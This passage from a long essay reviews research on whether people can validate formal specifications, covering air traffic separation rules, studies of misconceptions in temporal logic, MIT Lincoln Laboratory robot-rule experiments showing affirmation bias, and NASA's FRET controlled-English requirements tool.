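Replaying cleared flights is a very poor way to find rules that are too lax, which are the dangerous ones. A specification that never reported a conflict would have passed all 5,040 comparisons, outscoring the real one. The researchers had almost limitless records of safe pairs but only a handful of conflicts, which experts had to construct. They eventually cut the error rate from about 200 to about 10 in every 10,000 tests, but with so few conflicts among the tests, this improvement is little guide to how often the specification would miss one.

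Someone also has to supply the expected answers, which can be wrong. When the researchers displayed several apparent false conflicts graphically, the aircraft turned out to be in conflict because the client had sent incorrect flight data.

The researchers had a program revise the 2,000-foot rule to fit the test cases. After about two days of computing, it found a version that classified them all correctly, with an exception between 33,000 and 37,000 feet. It took those limits from the lowest and highest levels among the false conflicts, so a day with no traffic at 37,000 feet could have produced a different rule. The new version was also much harder to read, with many nested "not"s and "or"s. Unless an engineer rewrites such a rule, controllers can't check it by reading.

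FREE's simulator let stakeholders choose scenarios themselves. NASA's requirements tool FRET also includes a simulator, and researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory have had people draw their own traces. People who choose their own cases can try the ones that worry them, but they may not think of the case that matters.

### Why good runs are not enough

The FL 450 mistake changes the rule's result only when at least one aircraft is supersonic, both are above 43,000 feet and at least one is no higher than 45,000 feet, so subsonic traffic alone would never reveal it. The aircraft must also be close enough in other respects for the missing 4,000 feet to matter.

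Random sampling can still miss rare faults. If one scenario in a thousand would expose a fault, the chance that a thousand independently drawn scenarios all miss it is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. It takes about three thousand runs without a failure to be 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand would fail. This confidence applies only to scenarios drawn in the same way, so a sample of ordinary flights supports no conclusion about unusual ones. A run can also give the right answer because two faulty rules cancel each other out.

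A proof can cover every case at once. In *Formalization and Analysis of the Separation Minima for Aircraft*, Day, Joyce and Pelletier (1997) independently formalised the North Atlantic separation rules using tables and predicate logic. Automated checks for completeness, consistency and symmetry led them to an ambiguity in the rules.

Some questions have to come from a controller, such as whether two aircraft could ever get within some distance of each other without the software reporting a conflict. A specialist must translate the question into logic, often in a more general form. McCluskey and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that the formal question means the same as the original, so the controller has to trust the translation.

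## The Brown University study of how trained people read temporal logic

A controller who does not want to rely on a translation could learn to read the logic. In experiments, people who had taken a course read most short formulas correctly, but their mistakes were concentrated in a few constructions, and many people made the same ones. The fullest evidence on temporal logic comes from researchers at Brown University. Earlier experiments used Z, a notation that specifies software with sets and ordinary logic.

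### Experiments with Z

In *Formal methods*, Loomes and Vinter (1996) reported that people often abandon logic for rules of thumb when they reason about formal specifications. In *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot describe four larger experiments with 120 people, all of whom knew some Z and had training in logical deduction.

In one task, a program monitoring a nuclear reactor followed the rule that if the cooler's temperature exceeds the maximum, the reported status is not OK. Participants learned that the status was not OK and had to choose what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the rule allows the status to be not OK for other reasons. But "above the maximum" is a tempting answer, since "if" in conversation often means "if and only if".

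In this experiment, on if-then rules, participants were right 98% of the time when applying a rule forwards and 83% of the time when reasoning backwards from a false conclusion. In the other two kinds of task, no conclusion followed, which they recognised 85% and 73% of the time. They did better with realistic content (90%) than with colours and shapes (79%), but in the other experiments the abstract version was often easier, so meaningful names do not guarantee better reasoning.

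The wording of a rule also affects how well people reason from it. For example, "if the missile is not at the target, the report is Miss" is equivalent to "if the report is Hit, the missile is at the target". When the report is Hit, both rules imply that the missile is at the target. A statistical model fitted to the results predicts that experts would fail to conclude this 4.4% of the time with the first wording and 0.5% with the second.

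In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that team reviews may overlook shared errors like this. If five reviewers each have a 20% chance of missing a fault, and their misses are independent, all five will miss it about one time in 3,000. If they miss it because of a misreading they all share, the chance that all five miss it stays at 20%.

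Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer (2014), in *Formal Specification Comprehension*, were more optimistic. They tested 25 students after about two months of a Z course. Each question showed a small specification and some input data, and the students picked the possible results from a list. They correctly answered 89% of the questions that depended on the meaning of a symbol, such as the operator that overwrites entries in a relation. They scored 79% on implications, with 83% for a single implication and 66% for one nested inside another.

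The students did worst, at 63%, on incomplete operations, which leave some situations or variables unspecified. In Z, a variable that an operation doesn't mention may take any value, whereas in most programming languages a variable keeps its value if an instruction doesn't mention it. Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer suspect that the students read the specifications as programs. A reviewer with this habit could approve an operation that records a library loan without noticing that it could also change the list of members.

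Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer argue that their results cast doubt on the earlier ones, because their students understood implications well. But the students scored 83% on single implications, close to the 85% that Vinter and colleagues' participants averaged across four kinds of task. The two teams mostly disagree about whether an error rate of about one in six is high, which it is for a safety requirement.

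In a second questionnaire, which was closer to validation, the same students judged whether a specification correctly represented a situation described in words. The paper analyses which styles they preferred and how long they took, but gives no accuracy figures for those judgments.

### Four rounds and three tasks

The Brown study began with a talk on robot planning in which the speaker introduced LTL with a mistake that neither the speaker nor an audience with some knowledge of LTL noticed. Greenman and colleagues wondered how common such mistakes were, and investigated in four rounds over two years:

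- In spring 2020, 90 students on an applied logic course wrote questions for one another and answered them. Software favoured the questions that caused disagreement, so the researchers did not have to guess what students would find hard.
- In spring 2021, 57 students on the same course each answered 19 questions drawn from the first round or added since.
- In summer 2021, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL answered nine questions each. Most of them worked at least partly in formal methods.
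- In spring 2022, 11 students explained their reasoning aloud as they answered, which helped to separate real misconceptions from slips.

Participants translated formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. From the second round on, they also decided whether a given trace satisfied a formula. Most questions concerned a panel with red, green and blue lights. The first round served to find good questions, so the error rates come from the other three:

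| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula to English | 23% of 285 answers | 15% of 87 | 24% of 55 |
| English to formula | 47% of 285 answers | 28% of 58 | 47% of 55 |
| Formula against trace | 12% of 513 answers | 3% of 116 | 14% of 99 |

The last row counts only the answers in which the researchers identified a misconception, so the true error rates may be somewhat higher. These were also yes-or-no questions, so someone guessing would be right half the time.

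The errors were more uneven than the averages show. Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 who thought aloud had the same misconception about "until", so a specification that depends on that operator is much riskier to review than an error rate of 12% suggests.

### The catalogue of misconceptions

Greenman and colleagues sorted the wrong answers into a catalogue. The table illustrates five of its entries, each with a formula and a trace. The operator X means "in the next state", so X Red is true if Red is on one step later.

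| Formula | Trace | Verdict under the misconception | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red U Blue | Red stays on forever; Blue never comes on | satisfied: Blue may stay off | violated |
| Red U Blue | Red stays on forever; Blue comes on in the third state | violated: Red should have gone off | satisfied |
| F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red) | Red is on in the first and third states only | violated: Red came on twice | satisfied |
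| Red → X X X Red | Red is on in the second state only | violated: Red is off three states later | satisfied |
| Red | Red is off in the first state, then on forever | satisfied: Red comes on at some point | violated |

Half the students mistakenly read "until" as the weak until, which doesn't require the second event to happen. Someone who reads U this way would miss the problem with the second warehouse formula, which is false if the person never leaves. Two of the researchers made the same mistake.

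Other people assume that "until" means the first condition ends when the second begins. Asked to translate "(Red U Blue) and G Red", some answered that nothing could satisfy it, because Red would have to go off when Blue came on. The formula means that Red is always on and Blue comes on at some point. English encourages the mistake because "until" sometimes suggests that something stops. In *Eventually, Understanding*, Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2026) compare a robot whose motor is on until it reaches its destination with a robot that won't leave the dock until its battery is full. The first description suggests that the motor stops on arrival, but the second doesn't imply that the robot leaves as soon as it is charged. The formula "on U destination" is still true if the motor keeps running after arrival. To require the motor to stop, an engineer has to write "on U (¬on ∧ destination)".

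"Eventually" causes trouble because people expect it to apply at the first opportunity. When asked to write that Red is on in exactly one state, some people wrote F(Red ∧ X G ¬Red), which means that at some point Red is on, and from the next state it is off for good. But F can refer to any point, including the last time Red is on, so Red may have been on many times before. Twelve of the 57 students made this error, as did three of the 11 who thought aloud and some of the formal methods researchers. Greenman and colleagues found the same assumption in a published robotics paper.

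The most common error in writing formulas was to leave out "always" (G). Readers also assumed it where it was missing. They took "Red → X X X Red" to mean that whenever Red is on, it is on again three states later. Without a G in front, the formula applies only at the first state, and if Red is off in that state, anything may follow. The same omission in the first warehouse formula would leave "near → F[0,1] stopped", which protects only people who are near when the robot starts up.

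These misconceptions can lead readers to approve a specification that is too weak or too strong. Readers who supply a missing "always", expect "eventually" to pick the first occasion, or think "until" requires the first condition to stop holding believe the formula requires more than it does. They can approve a specification that is too weak, which is the more dangerous mistake. Readers who take "until" for its weak version, or who read plain "Red" as "Red at some point", miss a requirement and can approve a specification that is too strong.

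Replacing symbols with words does not solve the problem. In the notation the students used in 2021, the operator for "next" was "after", so "after Red" meant that Red is on in the next state. Some students put "after" between two clauses, as English does. Because the software treated a space as "and", it accepted these formulas but gave them a meaning the students did not intend. The course then renamed the operator, and the maintainers of Alloy, the modelling language, agreed to change how it treats spaces.

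### Why reading went better than writing

All three groups made errors about twice as often when writing formulas as when reading them. This is encouraging for review, since a reviewer only has to read. It also supports giving writers ready-made patterns, as NASA's FRET does.

Part of the gap may come from the marking, though. A computer checked whether the students' formulas were exactly equivalent to the right answers, while people marked the English, where vague wording can pass. The questions in the two directions were also mostly different. In the second round, 18 of the formulas marked wrong were correct under another reasonable reading of the English. For example, "Blue will turn on" could mean that Blue is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. Skill in logic would not have settled which one the writer meant.

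A more serious limitation is that participants could translate a formula without considering everything it permits. One question used the formula

G(Red → (X ¬Red ∧ X X Red))

which means that whenever Red is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after. Several people wrote that Red blinks forever. But a panel on which Red never comes on satisfies the formula too, just as a sensor that never reports anyone satisfies the warehouse formulas. Greenman and colleagues suggest that people might have avoided this error if they had also had to give one trace that satisfies the formula and one that violates it. That would be a cheap addition to any review.

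The study didn't ask participants to decide whether a formula matched a requirement, so its error rates don't measure how often people accept a wrong formula. The participants were also far from typical stakeholders. Siu and colleagues point out that all the earlier experiments they found on reading formal specifications used people with at least some training in formal methods.

### Finite traces and beginners

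The second Brown-led study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic* by Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, included people with much less training. It tested 31 students on an embedded systems course who had read about LTL in a textbook but had not yet had a lecture on it. They got 27% of the trace questions wrong, 48% of their English descriptions of short formulas and 66% of the formulas they wrote, so reading again went better than writing. After a lecture, 24 students on the course took a harder test and still got 39% of the descriptions wrong. These beginners had a technical education, and a pilot or a patient would probably not do better after the same preparation.

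Beginners also took X X X Red to mean that Red stays on for three states, a mistake that the group had not found among its better-trained participants. Several wrote G(¬X X X Red) to forbid Red from staying on for three states in a row, but this formula bans Red from the fourth state onwards.

The study's other subject was LTL on finite traces. Standard LTL assumes that a run goes on forever, but a recording or a simulation ends. On a finite trace, X Red is false in the last state because there is no next state. The blinking formula requires Red to come on again two states after each time it comes on. No finite run can meet this requirement once Red has come on, so on finite traces the formula is true only if Red never comes on. Seven answers did not account for this, including one from someone the researchers had recruited through a symposium on finite-trace logic.

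That group, which included leading researchers, got 8% of the trace questions wrong, 20% of the descriptions and 34% of the formulas. Expertise clearly helps, but it does not remove the misconceptions. Some members again wrote the formula for "exactly once" that allows Red to come on repeatedly.

### A tutor, and a way to avoid reading formulas

*A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) describes a free online tutor the group has since built. The tutor alters a correct formula according to the catalogue to produce tempting wrong answers. For "whenever the engine is on, the headlight will be on then or later", the right formula is G(engine → F headlight), and one wrong option drops the G. A learner who picks it has probably assumed an unwritten "always", and the tutor sets more questions on that point if the error recurs.

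By April 2025, about 254 people had answered 2,261 questions and got 23% of them wrong. Assuming an unstated "always" was the most common misconception, associated with 29% of the wrong answers. Users chose from a list instead of writing formulas, so this figure can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

The tutor also shows how hard it is to paraphrase formulas automatically. It has natural English for common patterns but translates anything else piece by piece. For example, it translates F(n → G z) as "Eventually, globally, z holds is necessary for n holds", which Prasad and colleagues admit is confusing. They avoided using AI models to translate formulas because a translation in a lesson must never be wrong.

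In their 2026 slides, Prasad and colleagues present PICK, a tool that spares people from reading formulas. An AI model generates several formulas for a requirement in English, and the tool adds variants that reflect known misconceptions. It then finds traces that one candidate permits and another forbids, and asks the user whether each trace is acceptable. It eliminates candidates based on the answers until one or none is left. In a study of people with essentially no knowledge of LTL, the median number of judgments needed ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the number of candidates. These figures don't measure accuracy, but the effort is small enough to ask of a busy stakeholder.

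With PICK, people judge behaviour, which stakeholders know about, and a computer finds the revealing cases. In the air traffic project, the controllers had to find those cases themselves in the simulator. However, PICK can only distinguish between the candidate formulas it has. If the candidates were the three warehouse formulas, it could show the creeping robot, which the first formula permits and the others forbid. It would never show the robot driving on while a failed sensor reports that nobody is there, because all three formulas permit that.

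## Two MIT Lincoln Laboratory experiments on validating robot rules

In the Brown trace questions and in PICK, people judged one trace at a time. In two experiments at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, participants had the harder task of deciding whether a rule guarantees a good outcome in every run it permits. In the first, 62 people answered correctly 45% of the time, slightly less than they would have scored by approving everything. In the second, participants averaged 65% on a test with fewer possible answers, and making them draw example runs first did not measurably help.

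### What participants had to decide

Both experiments used games on a grid. The first was capture-the-flag, in which blue robots had to avoid red ones that never moved. In the second, a single blue robot had to reach a goal square within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. Participants saw the starting positions and an STL rule for the blue side's movements. They had to decide whether blue would always win if it obeyed the rule.

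Here is a made-up example in the style of the second game. The grid has seven columns (X) and seven rows (Y), and the robot moves one square at a time up, down, left or right. It starts at X = 1, Y = 1, and the goal is at X = 7, Y = 1. A red player at X = 4, Y = 3 catches the robot on any of the eight surrounding squares. All time windows run from 0 to 30.

| Rule | In words | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
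| ALWAYS(Y ≤ 1) AND EVENTUALLY(X = 7 AND Y = 1) | Stay in the bottom row and reach the goal | Valid |
| ALWAYS(Y ≤ 2) AND EVENTUALLY(X = 7 AND Y = 1) | Stay in the bottom two rows and reach the goal | Invalid: the robot may walk within the red player's reach |
| ALWAYS(Y ≤ 2) AND EVENTUALLY(Y = 5) | Stay in the bottom two rows and visit the fifth | Invalid: no run can obey this |

Participants were therefore looking mainly for rules that permit too much. Neither experiment tested whether people notice a rule that forbids good behaviour, except when it forbids everything. The first rule in the table counts as valid even though it bans several safe detours.

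### The first experiment

Siu and colleagues recruited volunteers from the general public and also emailed formal methods research groups other than their own. Participants rated their own familiarity with formal methods. The researchers lowered some ratings after reading the participants' explanations, because a few people had counted everyday arithmetic as formal logic. After these changes, 13 participants were classed as familiar with formal methods and 49 as unfamiliar.

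Participants learned the game and the notation and answered practice questions with feedback. Each person then judged 30 of 60 cases and earned $5 plus 67 cents per correct answer, with a bonus for the best scores. For each case, they could answer that the rule was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that a plan could satisfy it and still lose.

The rules came in three formats: plain formulas, indented English text with words in place of the symbols, and decision trees. They contained 17 to 49 symbols. Siu told MIT News (2023) that the rule sets amounted to no more than a paragraph of text, much shorter than those of any real system.

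The average score was 13.6 out of 30, or 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. This was better than the score of about 33% expected from picking among the three answers at random. It was worse than the score of about 50% expected from answering "valid" every time, since half the rules were valid.

The format made no significant difference. Participants slightly preferred the text, and they disagreed about the trees, which some found the easiest format and others the hardest. If the three formats appeared about equally often, each accounts for some 600 answers, so a large advantage for text would probably have shown up. The text kept the structure of the formula, as did the English phrases that had not appreciably helped the TCAS II reviewers. The experiment did not test a freer paraphrase.

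Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly. Its rank correlation with the score was 0.28, so it accounts for about 8% of the variation in how participants ranked. Familiar participants were very confident, and about equally so whether their answers were right or wrong. Unfamiliar participants were only slightly more confident when they were right. An engineer would therefore learn almost nothing about whether reviewers are right by asking how sure they are.

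In the experts' defence, Siu and colleagues point out that people in formal methods usually write specifications or use them to learn about a system, and rarely check one by hand. The researchers suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance, where people practise finding ways to break rules, might prepare a reviewer better than training in writing rules.

### Affirmation bias

The participants tended to judge rules valid whether or not they were, which Siu and colleagues call affirmation bias. The participants judged valid rules correctly more often than not, but were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed blue to lose. Both effects were large (0.82 and 1.12 standard deviations).

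Average accuracy of 45% can include much lower accuracy on the invalid rules, which matter most. For example, if participants had answered correctly on 60% of the valid rules, they would have done so on only 30% of the invalid ones. Participants would not necessarily have accepted the other 70%, because the test also marked them wrong for rejecting an invalid rule for the wrong reason.

Siu and colleagues suggest two explanations. Psychologists have found that people take longer to process negative information than positive, and people tend to avoid the extra effort. Participants may also have stopped looking as soon as they found one winning plan. The second explanation fits the results well, because a rule that allows a loss usually allows a win too. In the grid example, walking along the bottom row obeys the first two rules, so anyone who stops looking after finding that path will approve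 both.

The researchers then looked for the same bias in the trace questions that Greenman and colleagues had set at Brown, separating traces that satisfied the formula from those that did not (mismatches). Right answers significantly outnumbered wrong ones except on the mismatches given to the students who thought aloud, of whom there were only 11. Mismatches also seemed harder for the larger group of students, but the pattern is much weaker than in the capture-the-flag test. Better evidence comes from *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026), in which programmers recognised 73.9% of correct assertions about code but only 49.0% of incorrect ones.

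The bias could be stronger or weaker at work. Participants did not know what share of the rules were valid, whereas real reviewers usually expect most to be right, which could make them approve even more readily. But a wrong approval cost participants only 67 cents, and a reviewer who could lose a job over one might check more carefully.

### Drawing runs before answering

In the second experiment, Hurley and colleagues drew on an idea from teaching that people may understand a rule better if they have to do something with it. They recruited 55 people, again mostly from the general public, asked four to think aloud, and split the other 51 into three groups. Each person judged ten rules as valid or invalid, with no third option. The rules used only "always" and "eventually", written as words, but were longer than before, at 43 to 97 symbols.

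The control group just answered, while the other two groups first had to draw runs on the grid. They had to draw three runs that obeyed the rule and won to call it valid, or one run that obeyed it and lost to call it invalid. For one of these groups, software checked every run and rejected any that broke the rule. After three failures in a row, a participant could give up on the question, which counted as a wrong answer.

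| Group | People analysed | Accuracy (± standard deviation) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 13 | 62% ± 13 | 20 minutes |
| Drawing, no feedback | 15 | 66% ± 16 | 36 minutes |
| Drawing, automatic feedback | 15 | 67% ± 16 | 40 minutes |

All three groups did significantly better than the 50% expected by chance, but they did not differ significantly from one another (p = 0.453). Drawing roughly doubled the time people took, with no detectable gain in accuracy.

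The table leaves out eight people whom the researchers judged to have given up on the whole task, for instance by spending less than a minute per question in the control group. Excluding them is reasonable in a study of whether drawing helps, but real reviewers also lose patience, so an organisation would probably get lower scores from a similar group.

The drawings show how an example can mislead. Without feedback, 34% of the runs broke the rule they were supposed to obey. When the rule was valid, correct answers came with runs that obeyed it more often than wrong answers did. This partly follows from the definition of a valid rule, which no losing run can obey. Anyone who wrongly rejected a valid rule and drew a losing run, as instructed, must have drawn one that broke the rule.

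When the rule was invalid, the pattern reversed, and wrong answers more often came with runs that obeyed the rule. These participants understood the rule well enough to follow it, saw the robot win, and approved the rule. Some of those who correctly rejected an invalid rule did so because they had misread it, drawing runs that it did not permit.

Automatic feedback should prevent such lucky answers. If the software also made sure that the run really lost, nobody in that group could have wrongly rejected a valid rule. All of the group's roughly 50 errors, except the eight questions people gave up on, would have been wrong acceptances. But Hurley and colleagues do not break the errors down by group, and across the three groups they found no significant difference in accuracy between valid and invalid rules. The second experiment therefore did not clearly reproduce the affirmation bias of the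 first, possibly because two of the groups had to draw three runs to accept a rule and only one to reject it.

Feedback did seem to make the task more bearable. Of the fourteen participants who called it confusing or frustrating, only one had received feedback.

### How far the scores can be trusted

It would be a mistake to conclude that accuracy rose from 45% to 65%. One rough way to allow for the different number of answers is to suppose that people know a fraction k of the answers and guess evenly among n options on the rest. Their expected score is then

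k + (1 − k)/n

A score of 45% with three options gives k ≈ 18%, and a score of 65% with two options gives k = 30%. The gap shrinks from 20 points to about 12, but that figure is uncertain because participants in the first experiment leaned towards "valid" instead of guessing evenly. The experiments also differed in the game, the length and wording of the rules, and the exclusion of people who gave up.

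The comparison between the three groups is also weak because so few people took part. The group with feedback scored five points higher than the control group, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points lower to 16 points higher. If drawing with feedback improved accuracy by ten points, an experiment of this size would more likely than not have missed it. The result neither justifies adopting the method nor shows that it fails.

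Each person also answered only ten questions. If every participant had exactly a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, luck alone would give their scores a standard deviation of about 15 percentage points, which is what Hurley and colleagues observed. A test this short can hardly distinguish good reviewers from poor ones. That may be why familiarity with formal methods no longer made a significant difference, though only seven participants rated their familiarity above 3 out of 5.

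Each participant attended one session, but much of the evidence that this style of teaching works comes from courses lasting a semester or more. More practice might help with validation too.

The task was also artificial. Winning has an exact definition, so a computer could have answered every question, which is not true of real validation. Hurley and colleagues needed objective answers to mark the test, and they argue that if people cannot validate such a simple goal, they will probably do worse on harder ones. This is plausible when the reviewer has to think through many possible runs. But none of the participants was a domain expert, and experts can sometimes catch errors more directly. The controllers who corrected FL 450 to FL 430 knew the right figure and did not have to imagine every pair of flights.

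Even so, these scores would have to improve a great deal to be acceptable for a safety rule. Hurley and colleagues say that accuracy between 60% and 70% would be unacceptable for most uses of automation.

### Why a good paraphrase is not enough

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that participants with no training in temporal logic could match queries written in it to descriptions of a simulated car's behaviour. However, some ignored the constraints on what happened between the start and the end. That could be a serious mistake in validation, because those constraints may be what rules out the dangerous runs.

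Understanding a rule perfectly would not solve the problem either. In the grid example, "Stay in the bottom two rows and reach the goal" accurately paraphrases the second rule. A reader who fully understands it can still draw three winning runs: one that goes straight along the bottom row, one that waits before setting off, and one that steps up and back down in the first column. All three obey the rule, but they are no evidence that the rule is safe.

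Losing runs are also common. If the robot never moves left and never visits a square twice, it makes six moves to the right, each in either of the two rows, so there are 2⁶ = 64 routes to the goal. To avoid the red player, it must stay in the bottom row from the third column to the fifth. That fixes four of the six choices, so only four routes win and the other 60 lose. A reader can miss all 60 because people naturally imagine a sensible robot, which would keep to the bottom row.

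One participant in the second experiment avoided this mistake by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught, which is the right way to look for a rule that is too weak. If the robot couldn't get caught, the participant checked whether it could fail to reach the goal in time.

### Claims of interpretability

Siu and colleagues ran their experiment partly because researchers in robotics and machine learning often describe temporal logic as interpretable. For instance, developers may have a program learn a formula from examples of a robot's behaviour, then recommend the formula over a neural network because people can read it. Siu told MIT News that researchers confuse precise meaning with interpretability.

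To see what supported such claims, the team searched the Web of Science database for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mentioned temporal logic together with words like "interpretable" or "explainable". Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people could interpret formal specifications. Three of those 25 cited relevant work from the social sciences, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than its own authors. One query in one database will have missed some papers, but finding no such test among 25 papers strongly suggests that they were rare.

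Siu and two of his colleagues from the second experiment later helped survey the field of explainable AI, which tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) found 18,254 papers and counted 128 (0.7%) that had tested an explanation on people.

That percentage is almost certainly too low. Suh and colleagues read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment", and counted all the others as having no human test. Their search terms did not include "user study", a very common name for such a test. An earlier survey they cite found that one in five of 300 papers at leading AI conferences involved users in the evaluation. Suh and colleagues say that even a tenfold error would raise their figure to only 7%.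 Their result for the papers they read is more reliable. Of the 237 that were on topic, 109 had no human test, even though their titles or abstracts contained such phrases.

### Proposed remedies and later tests

Siu and colleagues proposed showing people several specifications and asking which one is right, so that reviewers can't just say yes. The Brown group's PICK does something similar with traces, but the group has published figures only on effort, not on accuracy.

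In *Synthesizing Test Cases for Narrowing Specification Candidates*, two other researchers, Cunha and Macedo (2025), describe a tool that produces all the necessary test cases in advance, so that a domain expert can judge them in one sitting. Separating N different candidates requires at least log₂N cases and at most N − 1. For the three warehouse formulas, two cases are enough: the robot that creeps towards a person, and the robot that waits forever beside a person who never leaves.

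With only two cases for four candidates, the tool will select a candidate even if all four are wrong, because each of the four possible patterns of answers matches one candidate. Cunha and Macedo measured how fast their tool ran and how many cases it needed (a median of 14 for 28 candidates, with the faster of two methods). They did not test it on people, and they left temporal logic for future work. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) covers temporal logic on finite traces, with an algorithm guaranteed to find a distinguishing trace whenever two formulas differ.

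*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also uses an example to settle which of two formal versions a person meant. In its experiments, however, a program given the right answer took the person's place. This is a sensible way to test the software, but it leaves out human error, which the Lincoln Laboratory experiments studied.

Hurley and colleagues suggested that software could automatically show reviewers edge cases. STL makes this possible because it can measure the margin by which a run satisfies a formula. For ALWAYS(Y ≤ 2), the margin is the smallest value of 2 − Y during the run. A route along the bottom row has a margin of 1, and any route that enters the second row has a margin of 0. Of the 64 routes in the grid example, 63 have a margin of 0 and 60 of those lose, so a tool that looked for the smallest margin would very probably show the reviewer a losing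 run.

It would not always work so well, because a run that barely satisfies the formula is not necessarily close to one that people would reject. If the rule said ALWAYS(Y ≤ 5), a route through the fifth row would have a margin of 0 but could pass safely above the red player, while a route straight into the red player in the third row would have a margin of 2. Hurley and colleagues propose showing a varied set of such runs, which would reduce this risk but not remove it.

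The most similar later trial, reported in *Sketch-based Access Control* (2026), concerned access rules, such as who may use a guest Wi-Fi network and when. A system generated short scenarios at the boundaries of each participant's own policy. One participant, who had allowed access for "friends", restricted the rule to a list of approved friends after reading about a friend of a friend. Another added an exception after a scenario in which a guest needed the Wi-Fi one minute before the permitted time. Five participants changed nothing because the scenarios confirmed what they had intended. Participants rated their support for this kind of checking at 4.54 out of 5. The examples are encouraging, but the rating doesn't measure how many faults remained, and participants in the first Lincoln Laboratory experiment also liked a format that did not make them more accurate.

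Hurley and colleagues also suggested training people to look for loopholes, or recruiting reviewers who already do so for a living, such as lawyers, compliance officers and forensic accountants. No one appears to have published a test of either idea. The existing grid game would be enough for a first test if each person answered many more than ten questions.

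## NASA's FRET and the use of controlled English

Designers of controlled languages want specifications that people can read as English and computers can treat as logic. The best-documented tool is NASA's FRET, the Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, which engineers have used for an aircraft engine, a ventilator and several robots. They like it, and writing requirements in it exposes a lot of vagueness. Whether it helps anyone notice a wrong requirement is much less certain, because it gives common words fixed meanings that readers can easily mistake. In the first Lincoln Laboratory experiment, replacing symbols with English text made no significant difference to people's scores.

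### How FRET builds a formula

FRET's restricted English is called FRETish. A FRETish sentence has up to seven fields in a fixed order. One is the word "shall", which follows the component. The table lists the other six, as described in *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues, 2025).

| Field | What it sets | Examples | If the writer omits it |
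|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | the periods in which the requirement applies | "in landing mode" | the whole run |
| Condition | what calls for the response | "upon x" (the moment x becomes true); "whenever x" (every moment at which x is true) | no condition |
| Component | the part of the system responsible | "Robot" | not allowed |
| Probability | how likely the response must be | "with probability ≥ 0.9" | no probability |
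| Timing | when the response must hold | "immediately", "always", "within 30 seconds", "before y" | "eventually" |
| Response | what must be true | "satisfy motion_stopped" | not allowed |

The probability field and "whenever" are recent additions. FRET selects one of 560 templates based on the writer's choices of scope, condition, timing and probability. It stores a formula for each template and inserts the writer's variables, so the translation involves no AI and the same requirement always produces the same formula.

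The developers also test the templates. Software generates random examples, works out independently whether the requirement should hold in each, and checks that the formula gives the same result. *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements* (Conrad, Titolo and colleagues, 2022) presents a way to prove the translation correct. This is an advance on the air traffic project, whose translator added a convention that was not in the rules, but it does not show whether people understand a FRETish sentence the way FRET does.

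### One requirement, from sentence to simulator

Chakraborty, Rafiq and colleagues (2026), in *Plenty to FRET About*, used FRET for a robot that helps people get dressed. One requirement was that the robot must detect when it loses track of the person and immediately stop moving. In FRETish this became

Upon loss_of_user_tracking Robot shall immediately satisfy motion_stopped

With the names shortened, FRET generates

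(lost → stopped) ∧ G((¬lost ∧ X lost) → X stopped)

The first part covers a run that begins with tracking already lost. The second part requires the robot to be stopped in any state where "lost" is true but was false in the state before.

FRET also explains each requirement in English and draws a diagram of it. *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues) shows the diagram for a requirement that an autopilot stay engaged, with no other lateral mode active, for as long as it is in "roll hold" mode. A grey box represents the time spent in that mode, and a green band runs the full width of the box because the required response must hold throughout.

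In the simulator, each variable appears as a line that steps up and down over time. When the user changes a value, FRET recalculates whether the requirement holds at each point in time.

Suppose someone enters the dressing requirement and makes the robot lose track of the person from step 3 to step 8. The robot stops at step 3 but moves again from step 4, still unable to tell where the person is. The formula is true of this run because it concerns only the step at which tracking becomes lost. The creeping warehouse robot showed the same problem, but here an expert on the dressing robot and an expert on FRET had both checked the requirement. Another requirement in the set may forbid this behaviour.

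The simulator would expose the gap, but only to a user who thought of trying that run.

### Ordinary words with fixed meanings

Small changes in wording would have produced very different requirements. The table shows how four versions treat three robots after tracking is lost.

| Condition and timing | Stops, and moves again once it has found the person | Halts for one step, then moves while tracking is still lost | Keeps moving for a minute, then stops |
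|---|---|---|---|
| "upon", "immediately" | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
| "whenever", "immediately" | permitted | forbidden | forbidden |
| "upon", no timing given | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| "upon", "always" | forbidden | forbidden | forbidden |

Only the second version permits the good robot and forbids the other two. The fourth forbids the good robot because the response, once triggered, must hold for the rest of the run, so a robot that loses track of someone once is never allowed to move again.

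The main objection to controlled English is that stakeholders can misunderstand a requirement without realizing it. People who can't read a formula know that they can't, but anybody can read "upon loss of user tracking, the robot shall immediately stop" and believe that they have understood it.

FRETish makes the problem worse by accepting "when", "if" and "where" as synonyms of "upon". In everyday English, "when" and "whenever" are often interchangeable. Mavridou and colleagues added more alternative phrasings so that sentences would sound more natural, which helps writers but makes it harder for readers to see where the exact wording matters. One small word can change everything:

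- "When in standby mode Robot shall always satisfy stopped" means that the robot stays still throughout standby.
- "When standby Robot shall always satisfy stopped" means that once standby begins, the robot must never move again.

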